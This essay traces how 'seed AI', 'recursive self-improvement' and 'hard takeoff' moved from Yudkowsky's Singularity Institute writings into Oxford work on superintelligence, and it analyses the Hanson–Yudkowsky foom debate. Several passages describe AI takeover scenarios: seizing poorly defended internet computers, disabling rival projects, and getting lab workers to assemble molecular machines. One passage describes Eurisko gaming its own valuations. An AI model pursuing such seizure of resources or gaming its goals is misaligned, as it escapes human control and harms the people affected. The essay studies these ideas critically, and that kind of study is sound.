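# How "seed AI", "recursive self-improvement" and "hard takeoff" entered Oxford writing on superintelligence

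## What did "seed AI", "recursive self-improvement" and "hard takeoff" mean at the Singularity Institute?

Seed AI, recursive self-improvement and hard takeoff are terms from the early literature on superintelligence, meaning machines far more intelligent than humans. A seed AI is an initial AI that can improve its own architecture and that its builders expect to grow into a more capable AI. It grows through recursive self-improvement, in which the AI improves itself and the improved version is better at making further improvements. A hard takeoff is an AI's very rapid rise to superintelligence. The terms spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s through the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American theorist of AI, and of the Singularity Institute, a small organization he helped to found. Researchers at Oxford later adopted some of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom kept "seed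 AI" and "recursive self-improvement" in *Superintelligence* (2014) but used his own terms for the speed of the rise.

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who paid for its early work. The charity aimed to build an AI smarter than its makers. Yudkowsky used "the Singularity" to mean the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and he remarks on his personal site that it has little to do with Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) had already proposed a nonprofit that could pay for a prototype, support an open-source programming effort and later fund the final project. He expected it to start with one or two full-time developers. The Singularity Institute took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By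 then its researchers had given up trying to build such an AI and worked on the mathematics of safe AI design.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it in 2024. Its staff, including Anders Sandberg, Toby Ord and Stuart Armstrong, studied humanity's long-run prospects, especially the risks that could end it. Unlike the Singularity Institute, FHI wrote about superintelligence without planning to build one. The two circles still overlapped. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a design document of nearly book length, cites Bostrom's paper on existential risks. The economist Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate, disputed hard takeoff with Yudkowsky in an exchange they later published as a book.

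### Two older ideas

Both groups drew on a proposal by Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing asked how anyone could program a machine to pass for a human in conversation. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, rather than trying to write the adult mind directly. He did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the structure of the machine as the hereditary material and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can think of a change to fix it. The machine learns in this scheme, but only the experimenter redesigns it.

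In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" follow an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor Vinge quoted in *Technological Singularity*. According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, Good held research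 posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and at the Atlas Computer Laboratory when the paper appeared, so the idea's connection to Oxford is forty years older than FHI.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong for his premises. Even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements may not amount to much, since gains of a half, then a quarter, then an eighth can go on forever without adding up to more than one. Good's passage also gives no rate, so the explosion could take an afternoon or a century. Most of the later dispute is about how much each step yields and how long it takes. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing for the Singularity Institute, list both Turing and Good among those who had already discussed whether human-level AI would lead to something far beyond it.

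### Seed AI and recursive self-improvement

Good started with a machine that already outthinks everyone and left open where it would come from, while Yudkowsky started with a much less intelligent one. In a 1999 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky described a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It uses each gain in intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limit of the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create nanotechnology, machinery that builds things at the scale of molecules, with which it could presumably make better hardware. LessWrong, the community site that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, credits him with coining the term "seed AI". A similar idea appears in Karl Schroeder's novel *Ventus* (2000), in which people build a machine that knows how to build a machine smarter than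 itself, and that one builds another.

Yudkowsky summarizes Good's intelligence explosion as the idea that a sufficiently smart AI could rewrite itself, but Good wrote of machines that design other machines. If a machine designs a successor, the question is what goals it will give the successor, whereas if it rewrites itself, the question is whether it will keep the goals it already has. The second question became the Institute's central worry.

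Yudkowsky first gave the technical account in a single document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he announced in May 2000 as explaining "how to build a self-improving or 'seed' AI". Exactly a year later he split it into *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, which covered the design of the mind, and *Creating Friendly AI*, which covered its goals. In the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI*, he shortened the definition from *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, describing a seed AI as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement".

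A system can meet one of these three conditions without the others. Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, improved itself without much understanding. It consisted almost entirely of heuristics, which were rules of thumb written in Lisp, and some of these spliced and altered other heuristics. One of them turned "investigate extreme cases" into "investigate cases close to extremes". Many of the alterations produced code that crashed, which Eurisko discarded. Yudkowsky called it the first attempt at a seed AI, although it had no general intelligence and was far from able to rework all of itself. It is a rather weak precedent, since he knew it from Lenat's papers, having never found the source code, and later conceded that Lenat's results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated.

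The glossary has no entry for recursive self-improvement, and in the body of the text Yudkowsky sometimes writes "recursive self-enhancement" instead. The meaning is clear from the 1999 message, in which the AI uses the intelligence it gained from its first redesign to make the second. By contrast, a compiler can improve itself once without recursion. It translates source code into machine code and can make the result run faster, so compiling its own source code can produce a faster compiler. The faster compiler produces nothing better from the same source code, because it applies the same optimizations. Recursive self-improvement requires a system to get better at finding improvements. Yudkowsky's 1999 timeline did include a self-optimizing compiler, as a stage on the way to the seed.

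### How a seed AI would grow

The early texts describe a sequence of work that starts with a good deal of programming by hand. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, gives the fullest description of the starting point. (The paper was not published until 2007, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Goertzel and Pennachin, so a 2007 citation usually refers to ideas from five years earlier.) The paper describes intelligence as a system of many interdependent parts on five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A sensory modality is a module that does for the AI what the visual cortex does for a person. Yudkowsky rejected the search for one master principle, which he called "physics envy" and blamed for most of the past failures of AI. A seed is therefore primitive only by comparison with a human mind. It needs all the right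 parts, each in a crude state, working together as a "complete but imbecilic mind".

Yudkowsky argued that a designer could start with general intelligence, although evolution did not. Evolution has no foresight, so a new feature spreads only if it is useful immediately, given the genes that are already common. Suppose that an eye needs five independent genes and that each occurs in 20 per cent of a population. The chance that one animal has all five is 0.2 to the fifth power, or 1 in 3,125, and selection has little effect on an advantage that rare. Evolution therefore built very complex animals without general intelligence first, and produced general intelligence only later, by chance. A human designer can plan several parts and install them together, so the AI could begin as a primitive general intelligence and become complex afterwards. The argument shows that a designer is free of a constraint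 that bound evolution, but not that any designer knows which parts to install. Yudkowsky himself warned that the problem in AI is always harder than it looks, even after one has allowed for that.

In August 2001, *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky 2001) set two modest first targets. The AI's parts had to work in isolation, and then they had to work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought, meaning one that the programmers had worked out in advance, with all the machinery in place to carry it out. At this stage the humans make all the improvements.

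Next the AI must come to understand its own code. The glossary illustrates this with two thermostat programs. One turns on the heat at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74. It keeps the room at about 73, yet the number 73 may appear nowhere in the program, which cannot reason about its target or change it. The other looks up a target temperature and steers towards it. The first program's knowledge is procedural, present only in its behavior, while the second holds its target in declarative form, as something it can inspect and alter, though it still has no such knowledge of how it heats the room. A seed AI that can analyze its own source code can turn procedural knowledge into declarative knowledge and examine what each piece of its code is for. A later Alignment Forum wiki entry describes the requirement as understanding the purpose, syntax and architecture of the code. Yudkowsky thought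 that an AI might have a natural gift for this. People evolved a visual cortex but no "codic cortex", so a human programmer is like a painter who has to paint a picture pixel by pixel without being able to see it.

Yudkowsky names no single point at which self-improvement takes over from the programmers. In *Levels of Organization* he holds that once the system has any intelligence, that intelligence becomes a tool for building more. In the 1999 plan, AI first serves human programmers as a clever debugger and takes on more of the work later. *Creating Friendly AI* mentions a "takeoff point" for self-enhancement and presents two views of it. On the first, the AI must be close to human level to reach that point. On the second, self-modifying systems can begin an open-ended build-up without general intelligence. Yudkowsky advised designers to prepare for the second view, the more alarming of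 the two. The handover is thus gradual, with the AI doing a growing share of the work, and these texts give an observer no way to measure how far it has gone in a given system.

### A project with a goal problem

The Institute meant to carry this out. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky wanted the project finished by 2010 and preferably by 2005. These dates were deadlines rather than forecasts, because he believed that nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity and that an AI had to arrive first. He originally proposed an open-source effort and a whole industry to support it. After the Institute was founded, he added a note saying that a better understanding of seed AI had made most of this unnecessary, and that a private research team would now design the seed in three stages. His confidence in the smaller plan came from theory, as no results up to then justified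 it.

An AI that rewrites itself can also change its own goals. This had already happened on a small scale in Eurisko, where a piece of the program "cheated" by assigning value to itself. Yudkowsky thought the builders had to design the AI from the start so that its goals would survive. When a correspondent on a mailing list treated friendliness and "seediness" as separate applications that could run on top of a general AI, Yudkowsky replied in February 2002 that seed AI equals general AI plus self-improving AI plus Friendly AI. He guessed that the first would take 80 per cent of the effort and the others 10 per cent each. This definition is narrower than the glossary's, which leaves out Friendliness and so counts a self-improving AI with dreadful goals as a seed AI rather than a failed one.

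Yudkowsky proposed a solution in *Creating Friendly AI*. An AI that takes its highest goals to be correct by definition has a motive to resist anyone who tries to change them, including programmers who have found a mistake. He therefore wanted the AI to treat its goals as hypotheses about something outside itself, namely what Friendliness really is, and to treat the programmers' statements as evidence. Correction would then help the AI achieve its goal. He also proposed a safeguard called "controlled ascent", which depends on a good measure of improvement. A young AI would save its state and stop if its rate of improvement suddenly jumped, or if improvement outran the programmers' guidance, while a more mature one would slow down and consult them. Yudkowsky admitted that he was not sure any programming or training would create lasting structures in a system that was stupid enough when it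 took off.

The project did not produce a seed AI. LessWrong's entry on seed AI listed the Singularity Institute among the organizations pursuing one, until an editor marked the page out of date for that reason.

### Hard takeoff

The glossary in MIRI's reissue of *Creating Friendly AI* (p. 251) defines a hard takeoff as a mind's transition from "prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence to strong transhumanity or superintelligence" over days or hours. The change must be both large and fast, so neither an AI that improved slightly overnight nor one that took twenty years to reach superintelligence would have made a hard takeoff.

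The distance is large, but its endpoints are imprecise. "Prehuman" covers anything from a mere tool to a fairly mature AI still well below human level, and Yudkowsky called his definition of human equivalence "ambiguous and arguable". Strong transhumanity means a gap in intelligence like that between a human and a chimpanzee, whereas weak transhumanity is more like the gap between Einstein and the average person. Superintelligence also has a weak form, which is human thought at enormously higher speed. Read literally, the definition of a hard takeoff would therefore cover a case in which a human-level mind merely became vastly faster within a few days.

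The timescale for hard takeoff is not entirely settled. Earlier in the same document, Yudkowsky lists pairs of assumptions that a designer might make, and there hard takeoff means reaching superintelligence in "weeks or hours". Its opposite in that list is "slow takeoff", which means reaching transhumanity, an earlier stage than superintelligence, in months or years. The glossary has no entry for "soft takeoff", the phrase that later became the usual opposite. LessWrong's *AI takeoff* entry and an older copy of it together show how both terms were later used.

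| Text | Term | Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, glossary | Hard takeoff | Prehuman or human-equivalent | Strong transhumanity or superintelligence | Days or hours |
| Yudkowsky, list of assumptions | Hard takeoff | None given | Superintelligence | Weeks or hours |
| Yudkowsky, list of assumptions | Slow takeoff | None given | Transhumanity | Months or years |
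| LessWrong | Hard takeoff | An artificial general intelligence | None given | Minutes, days or months |
| LessWrong | Soft takeoff | An artificial general intelligence | None given | Years or decades |

A rise that took three months would count as slow by the 2001 usage but as hard by the wiki's definition. The wiki's definition also no longer required a particular end point, so "hard" came to mean little more than a fast local gain in capability. Comparisons between Yudkowsky's term and later schemes need to account for where the takeoff starts as well as how long it takes, because his can begin well below the human level.

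Yudkowsky used the list of assumptions to encourage designers of a Friendly AI to think like the engineer of a toll bridge, who assumes far more traffic than the accountant does because the two have different errors to fear. He argued that since a superintelligence could affect billions of people and a traffic-control AI a few million, a 0.1 per cent chance of the former deserves about as much weight as the certainty of the latter. That is a reason to prepare for a hard takeoff even if one thinks it very unlikely.

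A few pages later, Yudkowsky writes that he expects an "ultrarapid takeoff" because it is "actually the most likely scenario", and he derives the near-absolute power of the first such AI from "the maximum potential speed of self-improvement". But a maximum speed is only an upper bound. To show that the rise would probably be that fast, he needed a further premise, that each improvement would make the next one easy enough to keep the process near its limit. Good had left the same gap, and Yudkowsky returned to it at length in 2008.

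## What was the argument for hard takeoff that Oxford readers met in 2008?

Yudkowsky argued for the missing premise in two places in 2008, both with ties to Oxford. One was *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), an Oxford University Press book with chapters on dangers from asteroids to pandemics. Yudkowsky wrote the chapter on AI, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". Milan Cirkovic, an astronomer from Belgrade, traces the project to a stay in Oxford in 2004, and Bostrom names FHI as his home institution. Both editors knew the argument well before the book came out, since Yudkowsky (2006) thanked them and Hanson for comments on a draft. When he announced the chapter, Yudkowsky called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to link to it instead of *Creating Friendly AI*.

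The other was a debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Hanson, who taught economics at George Mason University in Virginia, was affiliated with FHI, but Yudkowsky was not, so neither the chapter nor Yudkowsky's side of the debate represents FHI's own view.

### A chain reaction under a sports ground

On pp. 323–328 of the chapter, Yudkowsky discusses how fast an AI might gain intelligence. He gives recursive self-improvement as the obvious reason to expect a rapid gain, citing Good's 1965 paper. He writes of a "huge jump" or "sharp jump" in intelligence and uses Good's term "intelligence explosion" for the scenario as a whole. He does not use "seed AI" or the Singularity Institute's term "hard takeoff" in these pages.

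Evolution and human learning also build on their own results. Yudkowsky argues that neither has led to explosive improvement because the process doing the improving stays much the same. Evolution produces better organisms, but it still works blindly, through mutation, recombination and selection. A few innovations, such as sex, only made it faster. People accumulate knowledge with brains much like those of 10,000 years ago. An AI, however, could rewrite the process that improves it.

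Yudkowsky illustrates how abrupt the result might be with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from layers of graphite and uranium at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The reaction grows if k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With 57 layers in place and the last control rod drawn out far enough, k was 1.0006. The neutron intensity doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

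Such a small excess over 1 matters because it determines whether the improvements run out. If one improvement triggers k others on average, and each of those triggers k more, the total is 1 + k + k² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1. The process therefore ends after about 1,667 improvements at k = 0.9994, but the total has no limit at k = 1.0006. In Fermi's pile the average lifetime of a neutron was about a tenth of a second, so two minutes held 1,200 generations, enough for the intensity to double, since 1.0006 to the power of 1,200 is about 2. The average was that long only because a few neutrons, 1.58 for every 242 immediate ones, emerge some ten seconds late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second and nobody could have controlled it.

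Yudkowsky draws two lessons from this. First, the physicists needed years to build the pile, but once built it ran at the speed of nuclear interactions, so the pace of AI research is a poor guide to the pace of a finished AI. Second, the pile's behavior changed abruptly even though the physicists added material slowly and steadily. Both lessons are sound and a good answer to anyone who infers a slow takeoff from the field's slow progress.

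The value of k decides whether growth continues, but it does not by itself establish that an AI's takeoff would be fast, because speed also depends on how long each round of self-improvement lasts. If a round took a day instead of a tenth of a second, an AI with k = 1.0006 would need about 1,155 rounds, or a little over three years, to double its rate of improvement. That would be a soft takeoff. Yudkowsky needs short rounds or a k well above 1 to get a hard one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round, or generation time, a neglected parameter. Growth can head for a vertical asymptote, meaning infinite capability at a finite date, only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

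Yudkowsky's case for short rounds rests on hardware. Transistors are far faster than neurons, and he calculates that physics would allow a brain a million times as fast as a human one, for which a year of thought would pass in 31 seconds (p. 331). One objection is that such a mind would still have to wait for slow human hands. He replies with a story in which an AI works out how proteins fold, e-mails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes them to order, and persuades someone to mix the vials that come back. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine that can build better ones, and the whole process takes about a week. He says plainly that he only imagined this. The story shows that slow hands need not be a permanent limit, but it depends on thought replacing nearly all of the trial and error that laboratory work normally involves.

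Yudkowsky gives further reasons for expecting a jump (pp. 325–326). Natural selection acted on our ancestors more or less steadily for millions of years, and then people went from caves to skyscrapers within a few tens of thousands of years. A promising prototype might also attract $100 million and run on a thousand times as much computing power. Yudkowsky doubts that this would make it a thousand times as intelligent. But the human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and the prefrontal cortex six times as large, so modest increases in hardware may support large improvements in software. He adds that observers who judge AI by the range of human ability might mistake steady growth for a leap.

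Yudkowsky admits that he has no precise calculation from a well-confirmed theory, but he thinks sharp jumps are likely and "constitute the dominant probability" (p. 336). He also assumes them because doing so is cautious and discourages people from building an AI they do not understand (p. 327). These two further reasons support planning for a jump but are not evidence that one will happen. He adds that a Friendly AI might be able to grow very fast but choose to grow slowly.

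Much of the chapter's advice depends on what Yudkowsky calls the first-mover effect, in which the future depends mainly on the character of whichever mind first crosses some threshold (pp. 335–336). He assumes that the first AI to cross it could wipe out humanity if it were hostile, and could hold off later hostile AIs if it were Friendly. Its lead could be short. In one of his examples, an AI solves protein folding three days before its rival and has nanotechnology six hours earlier, enough to disable the rival's research. In another, the first AI takes over the internet's computers and keeps the others out. As Hanson argued, a fast rise does not by itself produce such a winner, because many AIs could rise quickly together.

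### From cascades to recursion

In the debate, Yudkowsky divided the general idea of a jump into five sources of discontinuity. He described three of them on 24 November in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* and the other two, recursion and magic, the next day.

A cascade is a chain in which one development leads to a different one. Yudkowsky guesses that among our ancestors the ability to model other minds led to self-knowledge, which supported language, which led to politics and so to selection for the ability to outwit rivals. Farming similarly led to regular trade, which led to records of debt and then to writing. The pressure behind such a chain can stay constant while the results come in quick succession. He concedes that the fossil record does not show which step came when, and that predicting what will cascade is very hard.

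A cycle repeats the same step, using each round's output as the next round's input. His example is Fermi's pile, which he here calls an "inexact analogy" to self-improving AI. Uranium atoms are much alike, but a programmer cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so every round needs a new discovery. An AI therefore has no fixed k, although an observer taking a broad enough view might still estimate an average. This concession is significant because the sharp threshold in the 2008 chapter depends on k staying constant. If discoveries become harder to find, k can start above 1 and fall below it.

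An insight is knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Yudkowsky imagines creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, later the ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on, without ever evolving a general ability to add. A person who understands addition can handle every case. Insights can cascade, with one leading to others, but they do not cycle. Newton, for example, could not repeat whatever he did to invent calculus and get a calculus twice as powerful.

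In recursion, unlike in a cycle, the output of a step changes the step itself. Suppose, for example, that human engineers double the speed of chips every 18 months. If the engineers were programs running on their own chips, and the speed of thought were the only constraint, the second doubling would take 9 months and the third 4.5, and all later doublings would happen within three years of the start. Real chips also need factories and experiments, which would not speed up as much. Hanson wrote early in the debate that he was not sure he understood "recursivity", and on 5 December Yudkowsky was still explaining it, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*.

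Magic, the last of the five, stands for powers that nobody can yet foresee. The chapter compares it to a wolf's view of a gun (p. 333). Forecasts can indeed fail from lack of imagination, but this possibility gives no reason to expect one date or speed over another.

### Fizzle or explode

Yudkowsky's central claim, made in *Recursive Self-Improvement* on 1 December, was that when a process that is good at developing other processes starts developing itself, it should either flatline or go "FOOM", his word for an extremely rapid rise. He thought progress at anything like a human pace was very unlikely. The next day, in *Hard Takeoff*, he gave the reasoning in two equations. Let y be the level an AI has reached, t the time and m a constant. An improver that never changes gives y = mt, a straight line, like the income from a bond whose owner spends the interest. If the gains go back into the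 improver, then dy/dt = my, so y = e^(mt), which grows like compound interest.

He argued that recursion does this to a whole chain of such equations, so the result should either peter out quickly or shoot upward. A smooth and gentle rise, which he called passing through the "soft takeoff keyhole", would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, with its bumps in exactly the right places. Computer chips already improve exponentially while human brains do the research, he wrote, so it would be odd if the curve kept its shape once the improving computers took over the research.

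A simple family of equations, dy/dt = my^a, puts this to the test. The exponent a measures how strongly a higher level speeds up further gains. Starting from y = 1:

| Exponent | Solution | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| a = ½ | y = (1 + mt/2)² | Grows forever, but more slowly than an exponential |
| a = 1 | y = e^(mt) | Grows exponentially |
| a = 2 | y = 1/(1 − mt) | Becomes infinite at time 1/m |

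A soft takeoff does not require exponential growth, though Yudkowsky is right that exponential growth requires a to be exactly 1 and that nothing obvious would hold it there. With a = ½ and m = 1 per year, the AI reaches 4 times its starting level after two years and 36 times after ten, which is neither a fizzle nor an explosion. An exponent above 1 does not guarantee a hard takeoff either. With a = 2 and m = 0.01 per year, the AI takes fifty years to double for the first time and a century to reach infinity. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* objected at the time that the post set up a false dichotomy, because m can take any value and the equation contains no boundary between fast and slow. Ord adds another class of cases between the extremes, in which growth is faster than exponential but never reaches a vertical asymptote, such as growth in proportion to e^(t²).

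Yudkowsky defended the claim in the comments by restating it in terms of timescales. He said that people mistake the range they know for the whole range, just as they take livable temperatures for granted when most of the universe is far colder or far hotter. He saw no reason to expect an AI to improve at a pace that suits humans. This is a better argument than the one about curves, but it depends on how wide the range of possible timescales is. Suppose the length of a takeoff is equally likely to fall in any tenfold band between an hour and a million years. The two bands from one year to a hundred years then hold about a fifth of the probability, so a soft takeoff would be the less likely outcome but not a rare one.

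The timescales also depend on people. As another commenter pointed out, humans will do all the early work on the AI, possibly for many years, and even after that it will rely on the human economy for parts. Yudkowsky's argument is a strong reason not to simply extend today's curve into a period when AIs do the research, but it does not show what the new curve will be.

*Hard Takeoff* also makes a second argument, which doesn't depend on any special law of returns. Yudkowsky imagines an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned changes. It takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, which gives it 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times as fast, the fifty years shrink to five. Every later improvement to the code also runs on 10,000 times as much hardware, so it is more likely to lead to others, much as extra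 uranium raises k. He contrasts our ancestors' brains, which grew about fivefold in five million years, with an AI that might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

Extra hardware helps some programs more than others. Yudkowsky says he would not fear Cyc, Lenat's later project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, even on a machine the size of the Moon. A brute-force chess program needs exponentially more computing power to rise steadily in the rankings, whereas a human player seems to do so with steady study. Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff therefore assumes an AI that already uses computing power well. He uses the word "overhang" for another such resource, the speed of chips. Chips ran at two billion steps a second in 2008, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, so the first program to think well on existing chips might suddenly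 be very fast.

Yudkowsky now also says when he expects self-improvement to begin in earnest, which he had left open in the early texts. He expects "the real FOOM to occur" once an AI understands the theory of AI well enough to rewrite the standard university textbook on the subject, not when it can merely rewrite its own code. A commenter replied that if an AI has to reach that level first, people might have years or even decades of warning. Yudkowsky allows for a cascade that begins earlier, but he does not estimate how long an AI would take to reach that level.

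Because of these bumps and windfalls, Yudkowsky did not believe any mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff, so he stuck to qualitative predictions. One reader asked how he could then rule out a takeoff lasting six months. He answered that one can estimate the size of the keyhole an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing exactly where the asteroid will go. The answer is fair in principle, but astronomers calculate such a keyhole from known laws of motion, and Yudkowsky had no comparable laws for intelligence.

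### One project or a whole economy

Hanson accepted that improvement can feed on itself. He opened the debate by describing how tools help improve other tools, sometimes in a circle. When the circles are short and the help is strong, a set of tools can improve quickly in what he called a storm of mutual improvement. Such storms usually fade, and by his count no more than three in history had a large and lasting effect on the world's growth rate.

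Hanson built a thought experiment on this, which he and Yudkowsky reprint. A company called UberTool asks a venture capitalist for millions to improve a set of tools in secret. It plans to use each version to build the next, and to sell almost nothing until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success. He then asked why anyone should find it more plausible if the company were a small team of AIs, or a single AI.

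Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart understood early what such tools would look like and led a skilled team for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working system with a mouse, hypertext, e-mail and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if any group could have pulled far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools, it was this one. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that even a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

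He then listed factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. A lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when earlier wins make later ones easier. It shrinks when competitors need each other's products, share standards or learn what the others are doing. Our form of life left no trace of any rival on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had come to leak much more easily, a trend he expected to continue.

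This is a serious objection to the first-mover effect, even if Yudkowsky is right about recursion. A loop that runs through an entire economy can speed up growth without putting any one project in control. The historical evidence is thin, though, since it consists of three storms and one engineer. Engelbart's tools also left his engineers' minds unchanged, whereas recursive self-improvement changes the mind itself, as Yudkowsky replied in a post titled *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*.

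Hanson and Yudkowsky differed mainly on a question from Hanson's own list, whether intelligence depends on a few crucial design choices or on many small ones. Hanson assumed many small ones, because most technology has worked that way. Yudkowsky thought the human brain overtook the chimpanzee's after a fairly short series of changes, and he expected insight into AI to work the same way. Neither could show that his example was the right one for AI.

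Yudkowsky also denied that a community is a good substitute for a single mind. He argued that a thousand scientists who read each other's papers are not the same as one scientist who has read them all and can connect their contents directly, and that four chimpanzees do not add up to a human. He complained that people who thought groups were naturally superior had never watched a hundred humans compete with one mind whose brain was fifty times the usual size, but he had not seen such a contest either. He made a stronger argument about leaks, which was that rivals can copy a design, but an AI that takes over the internet's spare computing power can keep them from using that power.

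Hanson objected mainly to the idea that the AI revolution would happen inside one project. He thought that human history had passed through a series of exponential stages, each with a shorter doubling time than the last, and that another such stage could be very fast by today's standards. Later summaries nevertheless tend to describe the dispute as one about speed. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, for instance, describes Hanson's AI revolution as gradual, like the agricultural and industrial ones.

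In "Emulations Go Foom", on 22 November, Hanson himself described how a takeoff might be set off by brain emulations, which are programs that reproduce the workings of particular human brains. Carl Shulman replied in a guest post, "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". He argued that the first successful project could copy its best researchers and set the copies to improving the emulations, while its competitors still depended on ordinary people. Yudkowsky had applied "hard takeoff" to a seed AI in 2001, but Shulman used the term for a workforce of copied humans who do engineering in the usual way. Since human researchers already know how to do research, his version doesn't depend on an untested theory of how machines improve themselves. But it assumes that the project has enough computers to run the copies, and that it keeps them working on its own software when it could earn a great deal by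 hiring them out.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the matter again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, according to Dai and Crowley's wiki entry, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In 2013 Yudkowsky published *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as a "hopefully more coherent successor" to the blog posts. In 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson wrote a post called *I Still Don't Get Foom*. He still saw no good reason, in the book or in Yudkowsky's posts, to expect one small project to improve itself faster than the rest of the world put together.

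## Which of the terms did Oxford papers use before Superintelligence?

Bostrom had been writing about a rapid rise to superintelligence for ten years when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated hard takeoff on their blog in 2008. He discussed it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998), *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) and *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom 2003), all before he founded FHI. At FHI, Anders Sandberg reviewed the existing theories in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg 2009), which later writers cite as a 2010 paper. His blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010) describes a talk he gave with Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute.

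Bostrom wrote two further texts with people from the Institute. He and Anna Salamon wrote an extended abstract, *The Intelligence Explosion* (Salamon and Bostrom), dated January 2011. He and Yudkowsky wrote *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky), a chapter for a Cambridge handbook. The handbook was still forthcoming when MIRI issued its own version of the chapter in 2013 or later.

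| Text | Which of the three terms | Other words for the process | Credit for the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (1998) | None | "Positive feedback loop" | Nobody |
| Bostrom (2002) | None | "Positive feedback loop", "runaway process" | Nobody |
| Bostrom (2003) | None | "Sudden emergence", "singularity hypothesis" | Vinge, Hanson |
| Sandberg (2009) | None | "Intelligence explosion", "capability takeoff" | Good, Yudkowsky |
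| Sandberg (2010) | None | "Intelligence explosion", "sharp" and "softer" singularities | Nobody |
| Salamon and Bostrom (2011) | Recursive self-improvement | "Intelligence explosion", "takeoff" | Good for the explosion, nobody for recursive self-improvement |
| Bostrom and Yudkowsky | None in the account of the process | "Positive feedback cycle", "recursive scenarios" | Good |

### Bostrom before FHI

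The 1998 paper serves as a baseline because Bostrom wrote it in 1997, two years before the mailing-list message in which Yudkowsky described a seed AI. Most of it concerns hardware. Bostrom multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and concludes that the human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec's earlier estimate, based on the retina, was a thousand times lower. For the software, Bostrom expected researchers to discover the brain's learning rules and then let a machine learn much as a child does. He expected AIs to help build better AIs only after they had reached human level. He therefore didn't need a seed AI, because he relied on neuroscience to reach that level, while Yudkowsky relied on a crude AI improving itself.

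*Existential Risks* describes recursive self-improvement without using the term, though the mind that improves itself is an upload, or brain emulation. In Bostrom's scenario, an enhanced upload works out how to make itself smarter, and the smarter version is better still at designing the next one. Bostrom does not commit to a speed for this process. If it is sudden, he writes, one upload could become superhuman while everyone else stayed at roughly human level, and it could then prevent anybody else from uploading.

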